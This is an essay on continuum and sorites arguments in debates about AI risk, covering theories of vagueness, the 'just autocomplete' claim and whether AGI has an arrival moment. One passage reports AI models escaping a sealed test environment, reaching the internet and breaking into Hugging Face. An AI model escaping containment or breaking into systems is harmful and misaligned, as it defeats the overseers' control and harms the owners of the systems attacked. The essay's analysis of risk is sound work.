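# Continuum Arguments in AI Risk Debates and When They Mislead

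## What a continuum argument is

A continuum argument draws a conclusion from the fact that many small steps connect two cases. The conclusion may be that the two cases do not really differ, that taking the first step will lead to the last, or that the next step will turn out as the earlier ones did. Philosophers have studied such reasoning since antiquity, mostly with examples like heaps of grain and bald heads. In the debate over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause disasters, including human extinction, both those who think the danger is overblown and those who think it is grave use continuum arguments to support their view.

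Three slogans from that debate show the range of continuum arguments. People rarely state the premises behind them, so the premises below are reconstructions, each meant to be about as strong as the slogan allows.

"It's just autocomplete" refers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose basic operation is to predict the next piece of a text.

1. The word suggestions on a phone keyboard are harmless.
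2. A long series of text predictors, each slightly better than the one before, connects the phone keyboard to today's language models.
3. If a text predictor is harmless, a slightly better one is harmless too.
4. Therefore today's language models are harmless.

"We've always had automation" looks to history.

1. Machines have taken over one kind of work after another since the mechanical loom, and each time societies adjusted.
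2. AI differs from the last round of automation no more than that round differed from the one before it.
3. Therefore societies will adjust to AI as well.

"Small steps add up to catastrophe" comes from the worried side.

1. Each time people hand a decision to an AI system, they give up a little control over events.
2. No single handover costs enough control to give anyone a reason to refuse it.
3. The handovers continue, and people do not win the control back.
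4. Therefore people will eventually have too little control left to prevent a catastrophe.

Written out like this, the slogans are quite different arguments. The automation argument relies on a track record. The catastrophe argument depends on the claim that small differences matter in the long run, which contradicts premise 3 of the autocomplete argument.

### The heap puzzle

That premise has a famous ancestor. Historians usually credit the Greek philosopher Eubulides, of the 4th century BC, with a puzzle about heaps, and philosophers call arguments of its type sorites arguments, after *soros*, the Greek word for heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out as a chain of "if" sentences, roughly as follows:

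- A single grain of wheat is not a heap.
- If one grain is not a heap, neither are two.
- If two grains are not a heap, neither are three.
- (And so on, one grain at a time.)
- If 999,999 grains are not a heap, neither are 1,000,000.
- Therefore a million grains of wheat are not a heap.

The conclusion is absurd, yet each of the 999,999 "if" sentences looks true. The argument uses only one rule of inference, one of the most basic in logic, which lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Let N(n) mean "n grains do not make a heap". The premises are N(1) and, for every n, if N(n) then N(n + 1). The conclusion is N(n) for every n.

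The middle line, called the tolerance premise, is that one small step can never change whether a word applies. The term "tolerance" comes from the philosopher Crispin Wright's work in the 1970s. A sorites argument requires an ordered series of cases in which neighbours barely differ, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last. Such a series is easy to find for almost any everyday adjective.

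The tolerance premise is stronger than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry illustrates the puzzle with the word "child". The rule is that if a human being is a child at *n* days old, they are still a child a day later. The logician George Boolos pointed out that this rule also implies that if a one-day-old is a child, so is someone aged 36,500 days, or about a hundred years. Anyone who accepts the rule without exceptions has therefore accepted this absurd result, even if they never work through the days one by one.

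The argument also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such reasoning seems to show both that no number of grains makes a heap and that any number does.

Now replace the grains with text predictors ranked by ability, from a phone keyboard at the bottom to a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, at the top. The keyboard is harmless, and if a slightly better version of a harmless system is always harmless, then so is the superintelligence. But we can also start at the top. A superintelligence would be dangerous, and if a slightly weaker version of a dangerous system is always dangerous, then so is the keyboard. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so two sound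 arguments cannot contradict each other, and at least one of these must fail. If "dangerous" means "not harmless", they also share a premise, because both assume that a harmless system never sits right next to a dangerous one in the ranking.

So anyone who thinks that the keyboard is harmless and that a superintelligence would be dangerous has to give up the tolerance premise, and with it both arguments. A sceptic could avoid this by rejecting one of the end points, holding either that a superintelligence would be perfectly safe or that the series never gets that far. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes the second position in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He thinks that enlarging language models will not come close to producing such a machine. Whether or not he is right, this is a claim about technology, and the reassurance would come entirely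 from that claim, not from the small steps.

### Vague words, thresholds and new risks

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, in which it is unclear whether the term applies even when the relevant facts are known. "Heap" is vague, and so are "harmless", "autonomous" and "intelligent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is a borderline case of "tall" because no further measurement will settle whether he is tall. It contrasts him with a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not by looking at him, since his mother may be able to settle the question by calculating his body mass index.

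Arguments about AI often confuse these two situations. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks, works alone for hours but asks a person to approve every purchase. There may be no answer to whether it is "autonomous", but testers can find out whether it can break into a particular computer network. People can also decide too early that a question has no answer. For example, "Where does a snake's tail begin?" has an answer, because according to the same encyclopedia entry, one can locate the tail by following the rib cage to its end.

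A threshold is a value of some quantity at which a small change alters how a system behaves. Cooling water by one degree has little effect at 20 °C, but at the freezing point it turns the water to ice. Thresholds are features of the world, whereas borderline cases arise from how people use words. A quantity can therefore have a threshold even though the everyday word for it is vague, as "cold" is, and many vague words describe quantities that have no threshold.

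People in the AI debate mostly want to know whether a more capable system brings a new kind of danger or just more of the old kind. Here, a risk is qualitatively new if it works by a new mechanism, defeats existing safeguards, or can't be reversed the way earlier harms could. None of these requires a sudden jump in the system's abilities.

An incident from July 2026 illustrates the point about safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, call this a failure of security governance, note that the test environment had a loophole, and reject any talk of machines waking up. They may well be right. Even so, under the definition, the risk was new in kind if a barrier that had been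 good enough for weaker models was no longer good enough for these, however little the models differed from their predecessors.

### Four forms

Continuum arguments come in at least four forms, and they fail for different reasons.

| Form | Key premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification argument: no sharp line separates two things, so they are of the same kind | One small step never changes whether the word applies (the tolerance premise) | Clear cases on each side that differ in a relevant way |
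| Extrapolation argument: earlier steps went well (or badly), so later ones will too | Whatever produced the earlier results is still at work | A threshold, or a change in the conditions behind the record |
| Slippery slope argument: taking the first step makes a bad later step more likely | Some mechanism leads from each step to the next | Evidence that people can stop partway, and do |
| Accumulation argument: many effects, each too small to matter alone, together amount to a large one | The effects add up and nothing offsets them | Effects that cancel out, that people repair, or whose total stays small |

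The heap puzzle is a direct objection only to the classification argument, the one form that depends on the tolerance premise. The other forms can be good arguments. The mathematician James Franklin (2013), in *Arguments Whose Strength Depends on Continuous Variation*, points out that scientists routinely extrapolate. Astronomers check one method of measuring distance against another on nearby objects, where both work, and then rely on the one that still works farther away. But confidence should fall the further one extrapolates. Fifty years of river records give a passable estimate of the worst flood in a century, but a much less reliable one of the worst flood in a thousand years. Franklin admits that nobody has a general account of how fast such arguments weaken.

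Another of Franklin's examples applies to safety records. Everyone observed so far is under 5 metres tall, which supports the generalisation that all humans are. If an expedition credibly reported a person 4.99 metres tall, that person would fit the generalisation, but the report would all but destroy it, because height varies continuously and a person of 4.99 metres makes one of 5 metres very likely. Similarly, an AI accident that stops just short of disaster adds one more case in which no disaster happened, but it should make people less confident that none will. Records of survival are also weak evidence because only survivors can consult them. In *So, what's the beef with AI?*, the writer Carlos Orsi (2026) jokes that people who dismiss doomsday predictions will "be wrong exactly once", although he does not take the talk of extinction within ten years very seriously himself.

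According to Douglas Walton's *The Argument of the Beard* (1996), a slippery slope argument differs from an ordinary warning about bad consequences because it must claim that each step leads to the next until, at some point nobody can specify in advance, stopping is no longer possible. Accumulation arguments don't require one step to lead to the next. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, a dieter reasons that one more chocolate makes no difference to their weight. The dieter may choose freely every time and still gain ten kilos.

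The sentence "AI is just another step" can express any of the four. A software engineer may mean that AI belongs with earlier software and so carries only the risks of earlier software (classification). An economist may mean that earlier steps went fine and this one will too (extrapolation). A critic of the technology may mean that every step makes the next harder to refuse (slippery slope), or that this step adds another small loss to a long list of them (accumulation). *It's just a tool* (2026), from the newsletter Complex Machinery, describes generative AI as "a natural progression after mathematical modeling and then machine learning", which is a remark about history and does not by itself settle anything about risk. *AI is not "just a tool"* (2026), from the programming blog Brett Codes, complains about a similar ambiguity, in that some people say "just a tool" to make the technology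 sound trivial and others say it to excuse their own use of it.

Often the speaker isn't making a continuum argument. Riemer and Peter sound dismissive, but they base their case on claims about how current systems work. They write that a language model's internal settings do not change while it runs and that it holds no goals of its own, so engineers have to feed the goal back in at every cycle. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, is just as sceptical and checks the standard argument for extinction against the record of 2023 to 2025, step by step (AI that rapidly improves itself, then superintelligence, then lethal conflict with human aims). That record leaves out a year of very fast progress, and a model with fixed settings can evidently still break into a company. But these writers' objections are about evidence, so replying with the heap puzzle would not address them.

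The line is not always so easy to find. *AI is just a Text Processor* (Klapdor, 2026) makes the empirical claim that language models cannot develop into anything like intelligence, but it also suggests that calling them "text processors" makes the fear of doom look more absurd. The label covers everything from a word processor to a system that writes working code, which is a reason to doubt that it tells anyone much about danger.

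### The continuum fallacy and its opposite

The mistake in a bad classification argument is to infer "no difference" from "no sharp line". Logicians call this the continuum fallacy, or the argument of the beard, after a version in which someone asks how many hairs make a beard and ridicules every answer. Walton traces the second name to a 1930 book by Robert Thouless, who was more concerned with the argument's use in politics. In his example, a debater asks whether a working man with 25 pounds in the bank is a capitalist, and treats the lack of a good answer as proof that capitalists and workers do not differ.

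Walton shows why the tactic works so well. An objector can reject a vague word as too vague to use, then reject any exact figure offered in its place as arbitrary. A person who says that some AI systems are too dangerous to release can expect both complaints. Walton considers neither complaint unfair in itself, because asking for precision often helps a discussion. The request becomes a trick when someone presses it so hard that no answer could be good enough.

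Loki's wager is a closely related argument. *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error* (Boudry, 2013) recounts the Norse story in which the god Loki bets his head with some dwarfs and loses. He lets them take his head provided that they do not touch his neck. Nobody can agree on where one ends and the other begins, so he keeps both. The name now refers to the unreasonable insistence that people cannot discuss a term because they cannot define it, as when someone refuses to talk about the risks of superintelligence until everybody agrees on a definition of intelligence. Boudry writes about the boundary between science and pseudoscience, but his answer also applies here. Borderline cases do not undermine a distinction that has clear instances on both sides. Few philosophers doubt this, though they disagree about why it is so.

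The opposite mistake is to treat a difference of degree as an absolute divide. Many textbooks call this the black-or-white fallacy, though a few use that name for the argument of the beard. Thouless lists the two mistakes next to each other among the dishonest tricks of argument in *Straight and Crooked Thinking*. An essay in the New Statesman blames the black-or-white fallacy on a "discontinuous mind" that cannot see intermediates. The voting age is a harmless case, because people accept the line as one that has to be drawn somewhere, and hardly anyone believes that a birthday makes an incompetent voter competent. In the AI debate, the fallacy appears as the assumption that a system must be either a mere tool or a mind, or that AI will either kill everyone or do no serious damage. Orsi objects to the second assumption, writing that a future can fall well short of extinction and still be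 awful.

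## Why a distinction can be real without a sharp line

Philosophers have never agreed on where a sorites argument goes wrong. Their theories are easier to compare with a single example, a series of systems that begins with a household thermostat. The thermostat does one thing at a temperature that a person sets. Each of the 1,000 systems after it leaves slightly less for people to decide than the one before. It might choose one more setting for itself or need approval for one fewer kind of action. System 1,000 is an agent that picks its own projects, pays for its own computing and answers to nobody.

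The thermostat, system 0, is plainly not autonomous, and system 1,000 plainly is. Yet for any two neighbouring systems, it seems right that if the first is not autonomous, the second isn't either. If all 1,000 of those "if" sentences are true and the thermostat is not autonomous, then system 1,000 is not autonomous either.

### A hidden line

Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, think that one of the 1,000 sentences is false because "autonomous" has a sharp boundary. System 613 might be autonomous, for example, while system 612 is not. They think vagueness is our ignorance of where the boundary lies.

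The basic argument for a sharp line is that if system 0 is not autonomous and system 1,000 is, the series must contain a first autonomous system, immediately preceded by one that is not. Denying this means giving up some part of ordinary logic. Everett, in *Vague Disagreements and the Sorites Paradox*, quotes Sorensen's complaint that fewer than 10 percent of experts accept the argument, even though it is simple and, Sorensen thinks, sound.

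Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, asked epistemicists to make it credible that such boundaries exist and to explain why we cannot find them. Williamson has a good answer to the second request. A word's meaning depends on how a whole community uses it. If people had used "autonomous" very slightly differently, the boundary might have fallen one place lower, and nobody would have noticed. So a person who calls system 612 "not autonomous" is right only by luck. The underlying principle, which Williamson states in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, is that knowledge requires safety, meaning that we know something only if we were in no real danger of getting it wrong. We can know that system 20 is not autonomous, because no small change in usage would have made the word apply to it.

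Most philosophers are reluctant to accept that the boundary exists, because it is hard to see what could make system 613 the first autonomous one rather than 614. Everett can find nothing in the world, in our heads or in our language that would do it. Williamson replies that nobody, on any theory, can calculate a word's meaning from the facts about its use, so it is unfair to demand this of epistemicists alone. Sorensen replies, more boldly, that some truths have nothing that makes them true. If a shop sells two toothbrushes as "buy one, get one free", he thinks one of them is the one you paid for, although nothing determines which. Many readers will see this example as a reason to look for another theory.

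Worrying about a hidden line can also seem odd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hartry Field denies that a rational person can fear having just crossed the threshold into old age. It would be just as odd for an engineer to worry that a minor update had just made a system autonomous. The epistemicist can answer that the engineer should give each step some small chance of being the crossing. Suppose the engineer bets, for each of the 1,000 steps, that this step is not the crossing. Every bet looks safe, but one must lose, because otherwise the series would never reach an autonomous system.

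### A line on every way of drawing it

Supervaluationists think that the way we use a vague word leaves its meaning incomplete. Suppose our usage settles that systems numbered up to 300 are not autonomous and that those from 700 upwards are, but leaves the rest open. We could then make the word precise by drawing the line anywhere in between. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, and false if it is false on every one. "System 500 is autonomous" is therefore neither true nor false, but "System 500 is either autonomous or not" is true because it holds wherever we draw the line.

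In the sorites, some system is the last non-autonomous one wherever one draws the line. So it is true that some step crosses from "not autonomous" to "autonomous", and the tolerance premise is false. But which step it is depends on where the line is drawn, so one cannot truly say of any particular step that it is the crossing. Fine suspects that this shifting is one reason people fail to notice that the premise is false. Another is that any particular number would look arbitrary. That has nothing to do with vagueness, since it is just as tempting to agree that if some number of straws does not break a camel's back, one more will not either.

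The obvious objection is that this is a strange use of "some". It is like a detective saying that someone in the office took the money, but that there is no fact about who did. Critics suspect that supervaluationists have reintroduced a sharp boundary. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require one particular step to be the crossing on every way of drawing the line, and no step is. Rosanna Keefe, who has defended the theory in a book, grants that its consequences are odd but argues that its rivals do worse overall.

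Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, also draws a practical test from supervaluationism, which people can use without accepting the theory. The test, applied before reasoning from a vague premise, is whether the premise is true however its vague word is made precise. "A system slightly more independent than an autonomous one is autonomous" passes, but "A system slightly more independent than a non-autonomous one is non-autonomous" fails. Both sentences use the same vague word and the same tiny step, so neither the vagueness nor the size of the step can explain why the second fails.

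### Where the borderline cases begin

The numbers 300 and 700 were too neat. If one small step cannot take us from "not autonomous" to "autonomous", it is hard to see how one could take us from "clearly not autonomous" to "borderline". The word "borderline" has borderline cases too, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. In Fine's example, a man with slightly fewer hairs than his borderline-bald friend may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Replacing a sharp line with a middle zone therefore seems to create two sharp lines, and adding more zones creates more lines.

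Supervaluationists can say that "acceptable way of making the word precise" is itself vague, and apply the same analysis to that phrase. Wright thinks higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Sceptics like him point out that nobody talks about borderline borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness answer that people also avoid saying "a million million million", which is confusing but meaningful. Epistemicists have the least difficulty here, since for them the puzzle is only about how far our ignorance extends.

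This dispute is unresolved, but arguments about AI rarely depend on it. It concerns the edges of the unclear region, and the thermostat is far from those edges.

### Degrees, and how small doubts add up

Autonomy increases gradually along the series, so perhaps the truth of "this system is autonomous" does too. On the simplest degree theory, the sentence has a truth value of 0 for the thermostat, 0.5 for system 500 and 1 for system 1,000, and no step changes the value by more than 0.001.

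Degrees of truth cause trouble when sentences are combined. A common rule makes an "and" sentence only as true as its less true half. In "system 500 is autonomous and system 501 is not", the halves have values of 0.5 and 0.499, so the rule makes the whole sentence about half true. But system 501 is the more autonomous of the two, so the sentence ought to be plainly false. Fine made the same objection with a blob on the border between pink and red. It is unsettled whether the blob is pink and unsettled whether it is red, yet "the blob is pink and red" is false.

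Dorothy Edgington's degree theory, which Keefe examines, avoids this problem because its degrees combine as probabilities do. She calls them verities and describes them as degrees of closeness to clear truth. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if we decided to count A as true. Once we count system 500 as autonomous, we must count system 501 as autonomous too, so the troublesome sentence gets a verity of 0.

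Edgington can then use a result that the philosopher Ernest Adams proved about probabilities. In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. So the chance that the conclusion is false is no greater than the chances of falsehood of all the premises added together:

1 − P(conclusion) ≤ [1 − P(premise 1)] + [1 − P(premise 2)] + … + [1 − P(premise k)]

Ten premises that are each 90 percent probable can thus have a conclusion with zero probability. The same rule applies to verities. We can read each "if" sentence in the series as a denial that the line falls between the two systems it mentions. Each denial then has a verity of 0.999, which is 0.001 short of clear truth. The premise about the thermostat is perfectly true, so the shortfall comes only from the steps.

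| Steps in the argument | Total shortfall | Lowest possible value of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

A thousand premises, each 99.9 percent likely to be true, can therefore give a conclusion no support at all, but only in the worst case. If the doubts about 1,000 ordinary premises were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. The sorites is the worst case because the series must cross over somewhere and each step accounts for an equal share of the change.

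The sum applies to ordinary uncertainty as much as to vagueness. Examples include the engineer's 1,000 bets and the careful author who believes every sentence in a book but also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake. People can also use the sum to check long arguments about AI, whether reassuring or alarming. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that each new system will be as safe as the last has good grounds for confidence about the next ten systems, but may have none about the thousandth.

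Keefe accepts the arithmetic but doubts that it explains the heap puzzle. One can replace the 1,000 "if" sentences with a single general premise, that a system slightly more independent than a non-autonomous one is never autonomous. Edgington has to give this premise a verity of 0. Yet people find it as convincing as any single step, so being nearly true cannot be why they accept it. Edgington replies that the long version of the argument is the basic one, because a general statement depends on its instances. Keefe thinks people reason in the opposite direction. Nobody has ever considered step 237 on its own, and we accept it because we already believe that such a small difference cannot matter. Keefe seems right about this, but Adams's result holds on any theory of vagueness.

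Degree theorists also have to explain what the numbers mean, and why a system's autonomy should be 0.437 rather than 0.438. Sharp lines between values seem no better than a sharp line between true and false, and there are far more of them. A degree theorist can answer that the numbers are a model, much as a many-sided polygon can model a circle even though circles have no corners.

### A line that moves

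Contextualists think the line exists in any given conversation but shifts as soon as anyone looks for it. Delia Graff Fara's doctoral thesis, *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff 1997), describes an eccentric art collector who keeps her red paintings in one room and her orange ones in another. When she is given a canvas that shades gradually from red to orange, she decides to cut it in two. She can cut without thinking, hang the halves and remain proud of her system, but if she studies any proposed cut, the paint on either side looks too similar to separate.

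Graff argues that a vague word applies to both or neither of two things whenever their similarity matters in the context. Someone sorting our systems quickly into two folders may divide them after system 540. If the same person is then asked to compare 540 with 541, they will put both in the same folder. Each "if" sentence is true while we are examining it, but no single context makes all 1,000 true.

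Where we draw the line also depends on our purposes. In another of Graff's examples, two casting agents, one looking for an actor to play Yul Brynner and the other for one to play Mikhail Gorbachev, can disagree about whether the same man is "bald" without either being wrong. An advertiser and a safety inspector might use "autonomous" just as differently. But Graff holds that there are limits, since no standard lets us call the sun's colour green and every standard counts a clear afternoon sky as blue.

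Diana Raffman, another contextualist, predicted that people who switch from "blue" to "green" while going along a series of colours would, on the way back, still say "green" for some shades they had just called blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and two psychologists confirmed this in an experiment. She later adopted a different theory, on which a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even within one context. Someone going down a list of ballerinas from oldest to youngest could stop saying "old" at 33, at 32 or at 31 and a half without making a mistake.

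Critics of contextualism say that one can state the paradox while keeping the context fixed. Jason Stanley's version runs roughly "if that one is autonomous, then that one is too, and if that one is, then that one is too", and so on down the series. The adjective occurs only once, so its meaning seemingly can't change along the way. Raffman points to "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", where "big" also occurs only once but the standard changes anyway. A more serious worry is that an argument can be bad even if nobody ever thinks it through, so shifts in people's standards can't fully explain what is wrong with it. Contextualism may work best as an account of why the tolerance premise is so tempting. Graff offers it partly for that purpose, as something defenders of other theories could add to their own.

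### What the theories agree on

Nearly everyone in this debate rejects the tolerance premise as it stands. A few degree theorists count it as nearly true and blame the chain of inferences instead. The philosopher Peter Unger once accepted that there are no heaps. On his view no system would be autonomous, but similar reasoning would show that no system is harmless either, so his view doesn't help a sceptic about AI risk. For everyone else the clear cases stay clear, so the continuum fallacy is a mistake whichever of the main theories is right.

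This defeats classification arguments, but it shows very little about danger. A similar series could run from terse chatbots to talkative ones, and the difference between its ends would be real but probably wouldn't affect whether anyone gets hurt. Even when a distinction does matter, the danger need not begin where the word starts to apply. A simple controller on a pressure valve in a chemical plant can kill people, though it belongs close to the thermostat in our series, while a very independent agent that can only play chess may harm nobody.

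Arguments over borderline cases are often about where the line *ought* to go. Everett gives the examples of two people who agree that it is 52 degrees outside but argue about whether it is cold, and a student and a teacher who agree about what is in an essay but argue about whether it deserves an A. When a company and its critics agree on everything system 500 can do but argue over whether it is "autonomous", they are probably arguing about how much supervision it should have, and would do better to say so.

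### Was there a moment when AGI arrived?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, declared "Welcome to the AGI era". At the same briefing, as Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, recounts, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects that AGI will blend into existing growth and that nobody will be able to find the turning point even afterwards, according to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. It is tempting to go further and argue as follows:

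1. AI systems improved by small steps, and nobody can identify a step that turned a system that was not AGI into one that was.
2. If AGI were a real category, somebody could identify such a step.
3. Therefore AGI is not a real category.

Premise 1 may well be true, but Premise 2 fails on all the main theories of vagueness. An epistemicist thinks that AGI has a first instance which nobody can identify. A supervaluationist thinks that each precise definition has its own first instance, and a degree theorist thinks that "this is AGI" gradually becomes truer. The premise would also imply that there is no real distinction between children and adults. And there are clear cases both of AGI and of systems that fall short of it, at least in principle. A phone keyboard is not AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for such systems, includes a scale whose top level is an agent that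 can carry out every kind of human cognitive task in every domain. That agent would be AGI if anything is, whether or not anyone has built one.

A better objection is that "AGI" has competing definitions as well as vague boundaries. In 2023 researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while others define it by the ability to learn new skills. The same system can clearly meet one of these definitions and clearly fail the other.

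Real systems also don't fall into a single order like the 1,000 in our example. 吴 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a test of very hard mathematics and 41.4 percent on one that resembles office work. On a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in OpenAI's own, which lets the model keep its hidden reasoning between requests. An overall score can hide this unevenness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scheme that tests ten areas of human cognition and gives the older models GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores of 27 and 57 percent, though both had serious gaps in areas such as long-term memory. The paper treats AGI as a family of related concepts.

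A sceptic can fairly say that "AGI" has too many meanings to be very useful until the speaker picks one. That complaint rests on the competing definitions, so it would apply equally if AGI had arrived overnight rather than gradually. It also doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, since a model that does badly at office work may still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

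## The claim that language models are just autocomplete

One version of the autocomplete argument starts from a description that fits both phone keyboards and chatbots, and doesn't rely on a series of ever better predictors.

1. Engineers train language models to predict the next piece of a text, which is also what a phone keyboard does.
2. Systems that do the same thing differ only in degree.
3. Phone keyboards pose no serious risk.
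4. Therefore language models pose no serious risk.

The conclusion in 4 does not follow from 2 and 3 without a further premise, that a difference of degree never affects danger. This is the tolerance premise applied to the whole continuum at once. A reservoir differs from a garden pond only in how much water it holds, yet that difference is enough for a burst reservoir to drown a town. A more modest version of the argument is that things which work in the same way usually carry similar risks, so anyone who thinks language models are dangerous should explain what has changed. That is a fair request, and the answer depends on how the models work and what people use them for.

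*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) quotes two well-known researchers who compare language models to autocomplete. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called them "little more than autocomplete on steroids", and the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge complained that the AI the world had finally got does what every mobile phone does. Both were talking about how intelligent the systems are. Marcus has campaigned for stricter regulation of AI, so he does not take the comparison to mean that the systems are harmless.

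### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debate, describe how a model produces text, in outline as follows:

1. The model turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers.
2. It passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers for a token with information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for instance, the numbers for "it" take in information from "class".
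3. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
4. The software picks a probable token, adds it to the end of the text and starts again.

In the first stage of training, an algorithm runs the model on real text and penalises it for bad predictions of the next token. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words.

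Training rewards a language model for good predictions but leaves open how the model arrives at them. For many sentences, knowing common phrases is enough. But the only good continuation of "4,817 × 362 =" is the right answer, and since hardly anyone has written that problem down, the reliable way to predict the answer is to multiply.

Phone keyboards do much the same on a small scale. Apple's keyboard has used a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, since 2023. So premise 1 is true of this first stage, and may be more literally true than many people who repeat it realise.

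The first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Engineers then train it on sample requests with good responses, and after that on people's rankings of its answers, so that it favours answers people consider helpful, honest and harmless. The journalist Kelsey Piper points out in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) that critics coined "stochastic parrot" for base models, when this further training was just beginning, and that base models are nothing like today's systems.

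Training for problem solving departs further from autocomplete. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths exercise or a coding task with tests. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained this way directly from a base model, without first showing it worked solutions. During training, its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

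Such a model still outputs one token at a time, each with a probability. But the probability now reflects which tokens have tended to lead to a right answer, rather than an estimate of how a human text would continue.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Piper's commenters objected that all this only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. They have a point, since the output step stays the same and the first stage supplies most of what a model knows. But they need premise 2 to conclude that the model is a big keyboard.

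### One task, many methods

The simplest text predictor looks up the last few words in a table and suggests the word that most often followed them in its training text. The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* sorts the claims people make when they call language models parrots. It notes that one of these claims, that a model only reproduces such statistics, accurately described the language models of about 2010.

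Tables only work for short sequences, however. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word sequences. For sequences of 20 words the number is about 10⁹⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and almost none of those sequences has ever occurred. Chatbots give sensible answers to long prompts that nobody has written before, so they can't be looking the answers up. They do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that their ability to do this is limited and that they also produce text found nowhere in their training data.

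A language model counts as a Markov chain, a system whose next step depends only on its current state, if its state is defined as the entire text the model is working on. Any computer with a finite memory also counts as one in that sense, so the label rules out very little.

Millière and Buckner call the underlying mistake the redescription fallacy, which is to argue that because training made a model good at predicting tokens, that is all it does, and so it cannot reason. This argument leaves out the later stages of training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. *Against LLM Reductionism* makes a similar but more cautious point, that training on prediction profoundly shapes what models write, but we cannot infer from this how they work inside or which abilities such training can produce.

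The word "just" introduces a separate mistake, because evidence that a system is an autocompleter does not show that it is just an autocompleter. Cappelen and Dever call people who make this inference "just an X" sceptics. Similarly, the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player does not show that he is just a basketball player.

They also consider a better argument, which adds the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. They reply that nobody knows how to show this, for language models or for human brains, and that the argument begs the question. If "everything the system does" includes understanding, the sceptic has admitted that models understand. Otherwise, the sceptic has assumed from the start that they don't.

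The second reply is too quick, because a sceptic could argue the point without assuming the conclusion. They could describe a model's output neutrally, as strings of characters, argue that statistics account for every string, and conclude that we have no reason to suppose any understanding behind them. But this argument needs a full statistical explanation of the output, and the first reply is right that nobody has one.

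In *More Is Different* (*Science*, 1972), the physicist Philip Anderson gave a well-known reason to doubt premise 2 as a general rule. He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that we could work out from them how large collections of particles behave. One of his examples is itself a continuum. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second. Phosphine, which has the same shape but is heavier, inverts about a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it inverting at all. Although the same physics applies throughout, a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps its left-handed or right-handed form, a distinction that means nothing for ammonia.

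Anderson's examples show that a system can behave in new ways when it gets larger, but not every system does. A telephone directory with ten times as many names still works the same way. To find out whether language models behave in new ways as they grow, one has to examine the models. It makes no difference here whether their abilities appeared suddenly or gradually.

### Looking inside the models

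A model continuing "The keys to the cabinet" should choose "are", but a crude predictor might choose "is" because "cabinet" is the nearest noun. Modern models usually get this right. To find out how, researchers train a small program, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model might not be using it. So the researchers erase that information, leave the rest alone and check how the model's behavior changes. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, this made models worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that they had been using the information. In another, researchers trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were next to each other. The models still chose the right verb when many words separated the two.

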